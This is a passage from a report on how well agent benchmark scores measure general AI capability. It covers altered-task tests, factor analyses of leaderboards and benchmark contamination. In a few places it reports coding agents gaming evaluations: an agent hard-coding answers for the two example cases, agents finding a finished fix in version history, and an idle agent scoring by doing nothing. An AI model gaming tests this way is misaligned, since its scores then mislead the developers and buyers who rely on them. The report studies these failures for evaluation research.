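A higher score on the unaltered tasks didn't guarantee a higher score on the altered ones. Qwen3-32B passed 75% of the unaltered tasks and the smaller Qwen3-8B passed 67%, but both passed about 38% when the first call returned an error. Each figure has a margin of error of around 7 points, so the larger model's original lead is uncertain, and there is no sign of a lead in the error results. The closed model did no better than many of the others, losing 28 points to errors and 33 to misleading information.

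The test with errors has a debatable scoring rule. The model gets one more turn after the error and passes only if it then makes the correct tool call. This rule is sensible after a timeout, but after a message denying access, a careful agent might reasonably stop and tell the user. Lv and colleagues gave credit for stopping when a tool was unavailable. An agent that always retries would score well on one benchmark and badly on the other, so neither score alone measures judgement about errors.

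The errors are also far more common than in ordinary use, because every attempt starts with one. If a real service failed on 1% of first calls, a 30-point loss on those attempts would lower the overall pass rate by only 0.3 points. The result matters more for a shop whose software fails often, or for long tasks where at least one error is likely.

Zhou and colleagues also retrained a 3-billion-parameter model on altered examples, and their results make abilities look less separate than the OpenAgent results do. The examples covered wording, decoys and misleading information but contained no runtime errors. The loss from runtime errors still fell from 31.5 to 23.1 points, largely because the model gave up less often. In another experiment, they trained only on altered wording and decoys, and accuracy with misleading information rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. Accuracy reached 30.3% when the training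 also included misleading information, so training on wording and decoys alone produced a little over a third of that gain.

### High scores on two examples

Coding agents can also build other agents, and a developer may judge these by their results on a few examples. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading those examples can be. In ten of their 25 tasks, a coding agent gets a written specification and must build a complete agent, such as one that translates scientific papers or answers questions about a database. The coding agent can test its work on two example cases. The evaluators then freeze the finished program and run it on six unseen cases.

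Five models each attempted all ten tasks, for a total of 50 projects. In 11 of them, the finished agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples. Those 11 averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. The average over all 50 was 11.2, so the other 39 averaged about 11.6. In this group of projects, a score of at least 90 on the examples did not indicate a better agent.

Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026) describes how the Qwen3.6 model wrote a 2,073-line database agent that recognised phrases from the two examples and ran queries prepared for them. The agent scored 96 points on the examples. On the unseen cases, five of the six runs stopped almost at once because the agent didn't recognise the type of request, and the sixth looked for a table that didn't exist.

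Twenty of the 50 projects scored exactly zero on the unseen cases, in large part because of the scoring rules. A program first checks whether the finished agent started, kept to the time limit and produced readable output. A run that fails any of these checks gets zero, however close the agent was to working. Of 270 recorded runs, 157 failed, nearly always because the agent crashed or ran out of time. A project averages zero only if all six of its cases score zero. The zeros are therefore mostly evidence of broken software, and only weak evidence of how well the builder understood the specification. Reading the code wouldn't have revealed the problem. A model judge gave the code of zero-scoring agents an average of 44.2 and that of the others 45.8, excluding Qwen3.6, which did worst on both measures.

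More time helped, but the agents still scored much lower on the unseen cases than on the examples. Wang and colleagues rebuilt all ten agents with 1,500 seconds per case instead of 600 and an additional requirement on how the finished agents run. The agents then averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the unseen cases, and a third of the unseen runs still produced no valid result.

The gap isn't all due to tailoring to the examples, because the two examples cover only a small part of each specification and the designers deliberately chose unseen cases that test other parts. Five further tasks, in which the coding agent improves an existing agent, give a fairer measure because their practice and test cases come from the same pool. The improvements added an average of 13.1 points on the practice cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted tasks by keyword and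 gave each kind its own instructions. The score rose by 59.4 points on the practice cases and fell by 15.1 on the unseen ones.

The examples still helped. In a smaller experiment with two of the building tasks, two examples raised the average score on unseen cases by about 30 points compared with none. Four examples were no better than two on one task and worse on the other, though with only three attempts per condition, the lower score could be due to chance.

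Human developers who adjust a scaffold until its τ-bench score rises face much the same problem as these coding agents. If they keep checking the same tasks, those tasks are no longer a held-out test.

### Whether the tasks span the possible work

A held-out test is also weak if its tasks all require the same few patterns of tool use. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) measures this by reducing each task to its tool sequence, the ordered list of tools in the reference solution, and counting how often short stretches of these sequences repeat.

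Keren and colleagues compare the tool sequences that tasks require in two ways. First, they calculate what share of the short stretches within those sequences are distinct, averaging the results for stretches of two to six tools. For example, one shop task might require finding the customer, fetching the order, looking up a product and making an exchange, while another has the same first three steps but ends with a return. Together they contain six pairs of neighbouring steps, four of them distinct, so the ratio for pairs is 0.67. Adding a third task that repeats the first sequence with a different customer brings the total to nine pairs but adds no distinct ones, so the ratio falls to 0.44. Second, they count how many changes would turn one sequence into another, treating a swap between similar tools as a smaller change than a swap between unrelated ones.

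People usually write a benchmark task as a story and then work out which tools it needs, but Keren and colleagues generated the tool sequences first. A statistical model proposed sequences, and a language model rejected the implausible ones. The program then grouped 2,000 candidates by similarity and picked a central sequence from each group, and language models wrote tasks around these. Compared with a corrected version of τ²-Bench, the new tasks scored up to 111% higher on a measure of distinct stretches of tool calls, and the average difference between sequences was up to 124% greater. The original tasks evidently covered a rather narrow part of what the same tools allow.

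The table shows pass rates on the corrected original tasks and then on the new ones, with Gemini 3 Flash playing the customer.

| Agent's model | Airline | Shop | Telephone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% → 34% | 88% → 44% | 90% → 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% → 49% | 92% → 59% | 55% → 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 64% | 67% → 54% | 81% → 72% |

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same on the original airline tasks, but Claude scored 30 points higher on the new ones. On the retail and telecom tasks, Gemini led on the original set and Claude led on the new one. Someone choosing between them by the original scores could have picked the model that does worse when tasks are more varied or more difficult.

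We can't separate those two explanations using the table, because Keren and colleagues also made the new tasks harder on purpose. They made customers vaguer and less cooperative, and added decoys to the database, such as a fully booked flight on the right route. In a separate comparison with two agents, this step alone lowered success rates by 36% to 55%. Gemini 3 Flash's total decline on airline and shop tasks was 50% to 53%, so the added difficulty might explain nearly all of it. To test the effect of broader coverage alone, we would need scores on the new tasks from before they were made harder. Gemini models also wrote and checked the tasks, which may have affected Gemini agents differently from other agents.

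A benchmark can cover the possible tool sequences without representing the work that people pay for. For example, if 70% of a help desk's requests are about order status and 30% are exchanges, an agent that handles 95% of the status requests and 50% of the exchanges would succeed on 81.5% of all requests. A benchmark with equal numbers of each would give it 72.5%. A benchmark designed for maximum variety would contain an even larger share of rare requests, so its score could be further off. Variety helps to find an agent's weaknesses, but predicting its results in a job requires tasks in the same proportions as in that job.

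The gap is much wider for claims about paid work in general. The benchmarks in this report mostly come from customer service, software development, web research and office IT, where tools are fairly easy to simulate and outcomes are fairly easy to check. They contain almost nothing from nursing, teaching or construction. To measure how much paid work a set of benchmarks covers, a researcher could list the tasks in each occupation, weight them by hours or wages, and add up the weights of the tasks that have a counterpart in some benchmark. Even benchmarks that covered every customer service task would leave most occupations uncovered.

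### Tasks that the model has already seen

Developers train models on internet text that often includes benchmark tasks and their solutions, so a held-out test can unintentionally contain tasks the model has already seen. Unlike the coding agents that found a finished repair in a project's version history, a model affected by this contamination doesn't look anything up during the attempt, so the log may show nothing unusual.

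The best-known recent case is SWE-benchVerified, in which an agent fixes bugs in real open-source software and tests check whether the fix works. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said this because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

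These faults affect scores in opposite directions, and together they can reward memory over skill. If a model remembers the solutions to 20% of the tasks and can solve 60% of the others, it will score 68% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60), although it would solve only 60% of new tasks. If some tests also require a detail of the original repair that the task description never mentions, such as the name of a new function, a skilled model that has never seen that repair will usually fail those tasks, while a model that remembers it can pass. Among the highest-scoring models on such a benchmark, further gains may come mainly from remembering more solutions.

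One way to detect contamination is to write new tasks of the same kind and difficulty after the model's training has ended. Bean and colleagues' GSM8K example used this comparison, and scores fell on the newly written questions. If the difficulty doesn't match, the result will be as hard to interpret as the drop on the deliberately hardened airline tasks. OpenAgent takes another approach, using random place names so that no training text could contain the answers. The random names rule out remembered facts but not remembered procedures, which is why the same models could still fail when the dependencies changed.

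### If developers train on nearly everything

Someone could argue that the difference between general skill and practice on similar tasks will matter less over time. If developers train agents on enough tools, rules and error messages, hardly any task will be unfamiliar, and a shop owner who needs an agent to process an exchange won't care which of the two made it succeed.

The retraining experiments give this reply some support. After retraining with altered examples, the OpenAgent model went from almost never declining impossible questions to almost always declining them, and it recovered most of its losses on misleading names and redirection. The altered examples included redirection messages and permanent failures much like those in the tests, but Zhou and colleagues also found some improvement on a kind of fault that wasn't in the training. A developer who knows which changes to expect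 can evidently prepare a model for many of them.

Changes to tasks, tools and rules can combine in far too many ways for an agent to practise them all. With the 15 tools in τ-bench's shop, there are 15⁷, or about 171 million, possible sequences of seven calls. Most make no sense. When Keren and colleagues drew sequences of airline tool calls at random, a language model judged 6.7% of them plausible, and a similar share here would leave about 11 million. Training can cover only a tiny fraction of these, so the agent has to generalise to the rest. The debate about why benchmark scores rise together is partly about whether agents do this through one broad ability or many narrow ones.

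Broad training makes held-out tests harder for outsiders to interpret. A researcher who renames a tool can't tell whether a commercial model has already practised with thousands of renamed tools, because developers rarely publish their training data in full. Passing the test still shows that the agent copes with renamed tools, which may be all a customer needs to know, but it is weaker evidence that the agent would cope with kinds of change its developers didn't anticipate.

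There is less evidence on recent large models than on small ones, but it doesn't suggest that familiarity has stopped mattering. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, built two database agents that each scored 99 on AgentSWE's examples but 11.0 and 6.5 on the unseen cases. Its three attempts to add the same feature to a tutoring program scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 on unseen cases, so one attempt would have given a poor idea of what it could do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept between 80% and 90% of its original success rate on Keren and colleagues' harder and more varied tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash kept about 50% to 60%. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and none gave a large commercial model OpenAgent's reversed tools, the change that hurt the small model's performance most.

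## Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even quite different ones. This is the best reason to think that an agent's tool-use score is informative about its other abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they share. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.73, almost the same as the correlation between τ-bench's shop and airline scores. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in coding is therefore usually a fairly good guide to its rank in mathematics. However, Epoch AI required only five shared models for each pair of benchmarks, so individual correlations may be far off.

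### What one score predicts

Suppose a model scores one standard deviation above average on one benchmark, and the correlation with a second benchmark is 0.73. The best prediction for the second score is 0.73 standard deviations above average. Actual scores will scatter around such predictions with a standard deviation of

√(1 − 0.73²) ≈ 0.68

About 95% of models should land within 1.96 × 0.68 ≈ 1.34 of the prediction, which gives a range from about −0.6 to 2.1.

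If the second benchmark has an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 points, the predicted score is 61%, with a range of 41% to 81%. Without the first score, the prediction would be 50%, with a range of 21% to 79%. The first score narrows the range by about a third and raises the estimated chance that the model is above average from 50% to about 86%. This is useful for shortlisting models, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one of them.

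The calculation assumes that both sets of scores follow a bell curve, that the relationship between them is linear, and that the scatter is the same for weak and strong models. All three assumptions fail near 0% or 100%, where scores bunch together. Epoch AI's figure is a rank correlation, but this makes little difference because it corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.75 for bell-shaped data. The most important assumption is that the new model resembles the models used to calculate the correlation.

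### Better predictions from several scores

Predictions improve when they draw on more than one benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. They assume that

score = σ(*a* × (*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *a* = 1, a model one unit more capable should score 73%. Ho and colleagues fitted *C*, *D* and *a* to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

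The formula fits rather well even though it has no separate terms for coding, mathematics or tool use. It should fit badly if those abilities vary independently. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, R² averaged 0.81. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that. Epoch AI also compared the index with each benchmark separately. The correlations ran from 0.46 up to 0.96, and the median was 0.90. These figures somewhat overstate the fit, because each benchmark helps to determine the index.

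A fairer test is to predict something measured separately. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship between the index and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models in METR's data, then used it to predict the values for the rest. Predictions from the index had an R² of 0.85. Predictions from GPQA Diamond alone, a set of science questions, had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

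Six individual benchmarks predicted METR's time horizons better than the index did, including FrontierMath with an R² of 0.97, but none of the six shared more than 13 models with METR's data. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which means its predictions were less accurate than using the average time horizon for every model. A single benchmark can therefore predict time horizons nearly as well as the index or worse than a simple average, and it would be hard to tell in advance how well a given benchmark will do.

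A larger collection of scores strengthens the case. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23.3% of the table. They hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the remaining data. Their predictions were most accurate when they described each model with two numbers, with a median error of 4.6 points. They also tested 27 models released after the scores used to make the predictions. With five known scores per model, the median error was 4.83 points.

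The first of the two numbers tracks general capability, and all 133 benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction. The third version of BFCL is among the five that contribute most, so in this collection a function-calling score is closely tied to a model's general capability. The data are biased, because many scores come from developers' own reports, and developers choose which results to publish.

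*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts a model's scores on agent benchmarks from its answers to short questions that don't involve an agent. The method picks 100 questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks and predicts scores on GAIA and three software-engineering benchmarks. In a test on 14 models, with one left out at a time, the average error was 3.8 points, and the method picked the better of two models about 84% of the time. It cost about a hundredth as much as running enough agent tasks to get equally good predictions.

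Eleven of the 14 models had a close relative in the group, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so the method rarely had to predict scores for a model unlike the others. Of the 100 questions chosen to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, a text-only benchmark, 65 involve images. Song and colleagues explain that such questions best separate the leading models. A question can evidently help predict a benchmark score without testing the skills the benchmark requires, so even a very accurate prediction is weak evidence that two tests measure the same ability.

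### How researchers extract a general factor

To look for a general factor, researchers start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale each column to mean 0 and variance 1, then calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. Principal component analysis then finds weighted sums of the columns, called components. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most across models, and its variance is called an eigenvalue. The second varies most among the sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

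Take 12 benchmarks in which every pair has a correlation of 0.79. The first eigenvalue is

1 + 11 × 0.79 = 9.69

The 12 columns have a total variance of 12, so the first component accounts for about 81% of it. Each of the other 11 has an eigenvalue of 0.21. A large first component therefore mostly reflects a high average correlation and adds little independent evidence for a single ability.

Factor analysis, a related method, divides the variation in each benchmark's scores into a part shared with the other benchmarks and a part specific to that benchmark, which includes measurement error. Some studies report the first factor's share of all variation, while others report its share of the shared variation, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

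Researchers have to decide how many factors to keep. Even columns of random numbers correlate a little by chance, especially when the table has few rows, and these chance correlations produce some eigenvalues well above 1. In parallel analysis, a researcher generates many random tables of the same size as the real one and records their eigenvalues. The researcher keeps the first factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the first eigenvalues from the random tables, then applies the same rule to the second factor, and continues until a factor fails.

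Using this test, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 common benchmarks, accounting for 75% of the total variance. The test shows that the factor is too large to be explained by sampling chance, but it can't show what caused the factor. A factor that fails the test may still be real, since a small one may not stand out from chance when the data cover few models.

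### One factor and four work-like benchmarks

The most careful recent study of this question, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026; a different Zhu from the one whose team tested the idle agent), includes tool-use benchmarks. It uses a July 2026 copy of a public leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The leaderboard lists 548 configurations, each a model with a particular setting, such as high reasoning effort. Of these, 421 had enough scores to include, but most of the analysis uses the 96 that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

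Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or tool use. GDPval compares the quality of professional work products, Terminal-Bench v2.1 sets tasks on the command line, τ³-Banking simulates a bank's help desk, and τ²-Bench extends the shop and airline tasks described earlier. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and instruction following. Zhu wanted to know whether the four work-like benchmarks measure anything a general score misses, and fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before downloading the data.

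Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the random-data threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. The test therefore supported a single factor, with no separate factor for work-like tasks. Zhu still extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first was, and it accounted for 74.5% of the common variance.

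In the second test, Zhu removed one work-like benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A plain average of those 11 accounted for 77% of the variation, with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. The typical error was 0.68 in the worked example, which used a single benchmark. Representing each model by three factor scores instead of one average reduced the error further, to 0.43. Mean squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), so the factor scores contained useful information that the average missed.

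The two tests disagree partly because a factor can be far too small to pass the first and still pass the second. The first test requires a second factor to stand out from chance among only 96 configurations, while the second requires only that extra factors improve predictions by a small but consistent amount. The extra factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, so although the scores apparently contain more than one dimension, none is specific to work-like tasks.

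The predictive gain also depends on the statistical method. It appeared with two linear methods but reversed with two methods based on decision trees, which made larger errors overall. Zhu's stronger and simpler finding is that an average of 11 other benchmarks predicts scores on a work-like benchmark well. That average always included the other three work-like benchmarks, though, so the study doesn't show how well purely academic tests would predict those scores.

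τ²-Bench fits the pattern less well than the other work-like benchmarks. After an adjustment for release date, all four had their largest weight on the same one of Zhu's three factors. Terminal-Bench v2.1 had a weight of 1.01 and GDPval 0.84, but τ³-Banking had only 0.54 and τ²-Bench 0.50. The margin of error for τ²-Bench was wide, from 0.10 to 0.78. When Zhu grouped the benchmarks by their correlations, ten of them formed one block, including the other three work-like ones. τ²-Bench branched off separately, as did IFBench, a test of instruction following.

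τ²-Bench was also the only work-like benchmark for which the gain from three factors was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But its estimated gain, 0.038, was close to the average for the four, and only the margin of error was larger. The weight and the grouping are therefore better evidence that τ²-Bench is unusual. It may require something that the other benchmarks don't, such as dealing with a customer under a written policy. Or its scores may contain more error, since the audit described earlier found wrong verdicts on about one in ten of its retail tasks.

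### Release date and model size

Scores can also rise together because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. A table that includes both a weak model from 2023 and a strong one from 2026 will show high correlations between almost any two benchmarks. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor (R² = 0.505). Release timing and model scale alone accounted for 46% of the variation in the work-like scores, while a single benchmark with a correlation of 0.73 would account for 53%. The samples differ, but someone who knows roughly when a model came out seems to already have much of the information that one benchmark score would provide.

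This matters most to a buyer choosing between models released in the same month. Suppose release date accounts for half of the variation in each of two benchmarks. That alone would give them a correlation of 0.5. If their actual correlation is 0.73, the correlation among models of the same age is

(0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46

A model one standard deviation above the average of its contemporaries on one benchmark should then be about 0.46 standard deviations above average on the other, with a 95% range from about −1.3 to 2.2. The first score still helps predict the second, but much less than the original correlation suggested.

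Zhu removed the straight-line trend over time from each benchmark's scores and extracted the factors again. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no drop. With one row per model instead of several configurations of the same model, the drop was 24.1 points, but from a higher starting share of 90.2%.

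Whether to remove the trend depends on the claim being tested. Newer models have better data and training methods, so part of the trend is real improvement, and it should be kept when testing whether agents in 2026 are more capable than agents in 2024. The trend doesn't help show which of two new agents is better, so it can be removed for that comparison.

Size has a similar effect among open models, whose developers publish the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 4,395 open models on 19 sets of language and logic puzzles. The average correlation between puzzle sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part of each score that size predicts. One factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. Parallel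 analysis supported five factors, compared with one in Zhu's study. This is partly because chance produces smaller eigenvalues in a table with thousands of rows, so weaker factors can pass the test.

Kearns's conclusion that the general factor is an illusion produced by size rests on weaker evidence than it first appears. In a model that included size and an S-shaped relation between ability and score, three factors replaced the dominant one, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. A version with the S-shaped relation but no information about size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the S-shaped relation must have split the factor. The fall in correlations from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence that size matters, but it also shows that size explains only part of the pattern.

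The general factor may also be getting weaker. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared models from different periods on five well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released from April to September 2024. On four of the tests, its share fell to 64% among later models. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers specialising, for example in models that reason at length before answering.

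The 92% and 77% figures come from only seven models each, and the 64% from only four. With four models, the first component would explain at least a third of the variance, and usually much more, even if the scores were unrelated. Correlations can also fall because the models in a period are more alike or because most of them are close to full marks on the older tests. The first component's high share of the variance in Zhu's data from July 2026 suggests that the general factor hasn't disappeared, although those data include models of very different ages. For all the models that had taken the five tests, Krakauer found that the first component explained 90% of the variance, or 77% after adjusting for release date.

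| Study | Models and tests | Share of the first component or factor | After adjusting for age or size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 tests | 75% of total variance | not reported |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 tests | 74.5% of common variance | 59.6% (age) |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tests | 72% of common variance | average correlation falls from 0.64 to 0.48 (size) |
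| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | 90% of total variance | 77% (age) |

According to Krakauer, the first component of a set of mental tests typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores. Most of the shares for AI models are higher, but this doesn't mean that models have more general intelligence than people do, because models are often successive products designed to improve on earlier ones, while the test takers in human studies usually are not.

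### One underlying ability or many improvements

Two very different explanations would produce much the same correlations. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls them "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of these abilities.

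The first component in Epoch AI's analysis accounted for about half of the variance in benchmark scores, and the second was only just larger than random data would produce. Several benchmarks of computer use and office work have high positive weights on the second component, while two tests of visual understanding and the hardest tier of FrontierMath have negative weights. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

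Epoch AI reads this as a small piece of evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and agents, and its models improved at those without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. If a single ability determined performance on every task, concentrating on some tasks should not have produced such uneven improvement. Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude models did better than their formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark that uses images.

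But this component is on the borderline of what chance could produce, so it can't support much. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models, which could exaggerate resemblances within a family such as Claude. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's larger collection is a partial check. Four of the five models at one end of its second component are Claude models. Competition mathematics is again at the other end, but so are two benchmarks of agentic web search. The difference between developers seems to recur, but the larger collection doesn't seem to support describing it as a talent for agent tasks in general.

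Psychologists have a third explanation, which falls somewhere between Epoch AI's two. Krakauer describes Thomson's 1916 theory that tests can correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities. If two benchmarks each depend equally on 100 independent skills and share 73 of them, their scores will correlate at 0.73 without any general ability. The theory is plausible for agents, since nearly every benchmark requires a model to understand instructions and produce an answer in the right form. Improving a skill would raise both scores only if both benchmarks depend on it.

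An unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for would be a good way to tell these explanations apart. If scores on it still followed the general factor, the deep explanation would become more likely. But Epoch AI points out that outsiders don't know what models have seen in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual for them. Controlled training avoids this problem. The OpenAgent retraining results are evidence for separate abilities in one small model, but large models may use more of the same abilities across tasks.

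### A new model trained narrowly on tool use

The choice between explanations may not matter much to a buyer of a large general-purpose model. If the developer works on everything at once, a high tool-use score will usually come with high scores elsewhere, whatever the reason. The choice matters a great deal for a model trained mainly to make function calls. That training would also improve the model's planning and reasoning if the deep explanation is right, but it might improve only the function calls if the contingent one is. In that case, the correlation of 0.73 would no longer apply, because it came from models trained differently.

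Suppose a model scores average on BFCL and on a planning benchmark, and the two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.73 across existing models. Its developer then trains it on thousands of function calls, and its BFCL score rises to two standard deviations above average. The correlation now predicts a planning score 1.46 standard deviations above average, with a 95% range of 0.1 to 2.8. If the training didn't affect planning, the planning score is still average, which is just outside that range. If the BFCL score had risen by only one standard deviation, the range would be −0.6 to 2.1, and an average planning score wouldn't look surprising.

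Methods that use many benchmarks have the same weakness if their data come only from broadly trained models. Song and colleagues warn that their predictions may become less accurate for a model whose architecture or training is substantially different, and they recommend regularly updating the group of models used to make them. An update would help only if it added narrowly trained models, and even then a model specialized in tool use might not resemble one specialized in mathematics.

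Measuring a few other abilities directly is safer. Epoch AI requires scores on at least four benchmarks before it gives a model a general index, and says that highly specialised models may get a low index despite being very capable in their own field. For the function-calling model, a high BFCL score beside poor results in coding, science and planning would reveal the specialisation. These extra tests would be most useful for small models and for fine-tuned versions of existing models, where a developer can easily raise one score without improving the rest.

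## Where benchmark scores come apart

A model that makes function calls well but plans badly shows a dissociation, meaning it does well on one test and badly on another that people thought needed the same ability. Dissociations are the main evidence against treating a tool-use score as a measure of general capability, but they are easy to find by accident, because two tests can differ in many ways besides the abilities they require.

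### What a dissociation proves

Suppose an agent passes 90% of single function calls and 40% of long customer-service tasks. This gap doesn't show that the two tests need different abilities, because the long tasks may simply require more of the same ability, as a high bar takes more jumping ability to clear than a low one.

Now suppose agent Y passes 70% of the single calls and 60% of the long tasks, so it trails X on the single calls but leads by 20 points on the long tasks. At least two things must affect the scores, because if one ability determined both, X would lead on both. Difficulty alone can't explain the reversal, because both agents took the same tests. Psychologists call a pair of opposite patterns a double dissociation. For example, the apes Trudi and Viringika each solved only the trap task that the other failed.

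A double dissociation doesn't show which two factors produced it, and one of them may have nothing to do with ability. The simplest such factor is chance. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compared coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and split the results by software project. In 32% of pairs, the agent with the lower overall rank did better on at least one project. On the astropy project, the second-ranked agent solved 54.5% of the tasks and the third-ranked agent solved 77.3%. These percentages match 12 and 17 tasks out of 22, a difference of five tasks. Two equally good agents would differ by that much in roughly one comparison in ten, and there are many projects and pairs where such a reversal could appear.

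A score ceiling can also create a false reversal in rankings. If faulty grading limits an easy test to 97%, a strong agent and a mediocre one may both score about 96%, and either could come out ahead. The mediocre agent might then lead on the easy test and trail on a harder one, even though the two agents differ in only one ability. Grading can also cause a false reversal when only one of the tests rewards agents for leaving a database unchanged.

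Scores also depend on the answer format. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* gave models the same 200 puzzles about patterns in strings of characters twice, once with eight answers to choose from and once with a blank to fill in. With choices, xAI's Grok 4 Fast got 69% right and GPT-5 got 54%. Without choices, Grok got 55.5% and GPT-5 got 60.5%. GPT-5's 5-point lead without choices is within the margin of error, but Grok's 15-point lead clearly disappeared. Part of the explanation may be that GPT-5 reasoned at length before answering and Grok did not, because models that could turn such reasoning off did better on the multiple-choice version without it.

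The best way to rule out these artefacts is to change one thing in copies of the same model. In OpenAgent's retraining, for example, practice with unexpected messages hardly affected how often the model declined impossible questions. Comparisons between finished models are weaker evidence because those models differ in many ways at once.

### Twenty categories of function calls

BFCL reports scores in 20 categories, which might suggest that it measures 20 skills. Sha and Zhao estimate how many it really distinguishes with a number they call effective dimensionality (ED). They start with a table of passes and failures that has a row for each task and a column for each model. They subtract each task's average pass rate, which removes differences in difficulty, and split the remaining variation into components. If λᵢ is the share of the variation that belongs to component *i*, then

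ED = 1 / Σ λᵢ²

An equivalent formula in the paper is (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴, where the σᵢ are the singular values of the table and σᵢ² is proportional to λᵢ. Two components with half the variation each give 1/(0.5² + 0.5²) = 2. If one has 90% and the other 10%, they give 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2.

In BFCL's data, which cover 1,000 items and 109 models, the largest component accounts for 81% of the variation. That share alone limits ED to at most 1/0.81², or about 1.5, which is the value Sha and Zhao report. Most of the differences between models therefore lie on a single scale.

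Sha and Zhao also grouped the categories by how similarly they rank the models. They found seven groups, although the categories they list add up to 19.

| Group | Number of categories |
|---|---|
| Choosing and combining several functions | 6 |
| Conversations of several turns | 5 |
| Simple calls, in Python, Java and JavaScript | 3 |
| Web search | 2 |
| Sensitivity to format | 1 |
| Recognising that no function fits | 1 |
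| Recognising that no function fits, "live" version | 1 |

The live version uses functions contributed by companies and developers, and the correct response is to make no call. Models that do well on this version tend to do worse in most other categories. These negative correlations can't be very strong, because the grouping method ignored their sign and would otherwise have put this category in the same group as the others.

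One explanation is that some models call tools too readily, which raises their scores when a call is needed and lowers them when it isn't. But a model too weak to produce a valid call would also pass every item where no call is needed, just as the idle agent gets credit on τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing. Such models would create a negative correlation without showing any skill at declining. Repeating the analysis with only models that pass nearly all the simple calls would help distinguish the two explanations.

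Seven groups are compatible with an ED of 1.5 because ED gives most weight to differences that affect many items. A distinct skill that matters only in one small category hardly changes it, so ED is a poor count of abilities. Sha and Zhao describe it as an upper bound on the number of dimensions, but parallel analysis, which compares the results with random data, found three factors in BFCL. When Sha and Zhao also removed each model's average pass rate, BFCL's ED rose to 3.6, so the differences that remain after allowing for overall skill are more varied. A shop choosing an agent could use the BFCL total to judge the agent's function calls in general, but would need the separate category scores to judge whether it avoids making calls when it shouldn't.

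The ED also depends on how finely the data is divided. GAIA has an ED of only 1.2, but Sha and Zhao had just one result for each of its three difficulty levels, so its ED could not have exceeded 3.

### A correlation that changes sign

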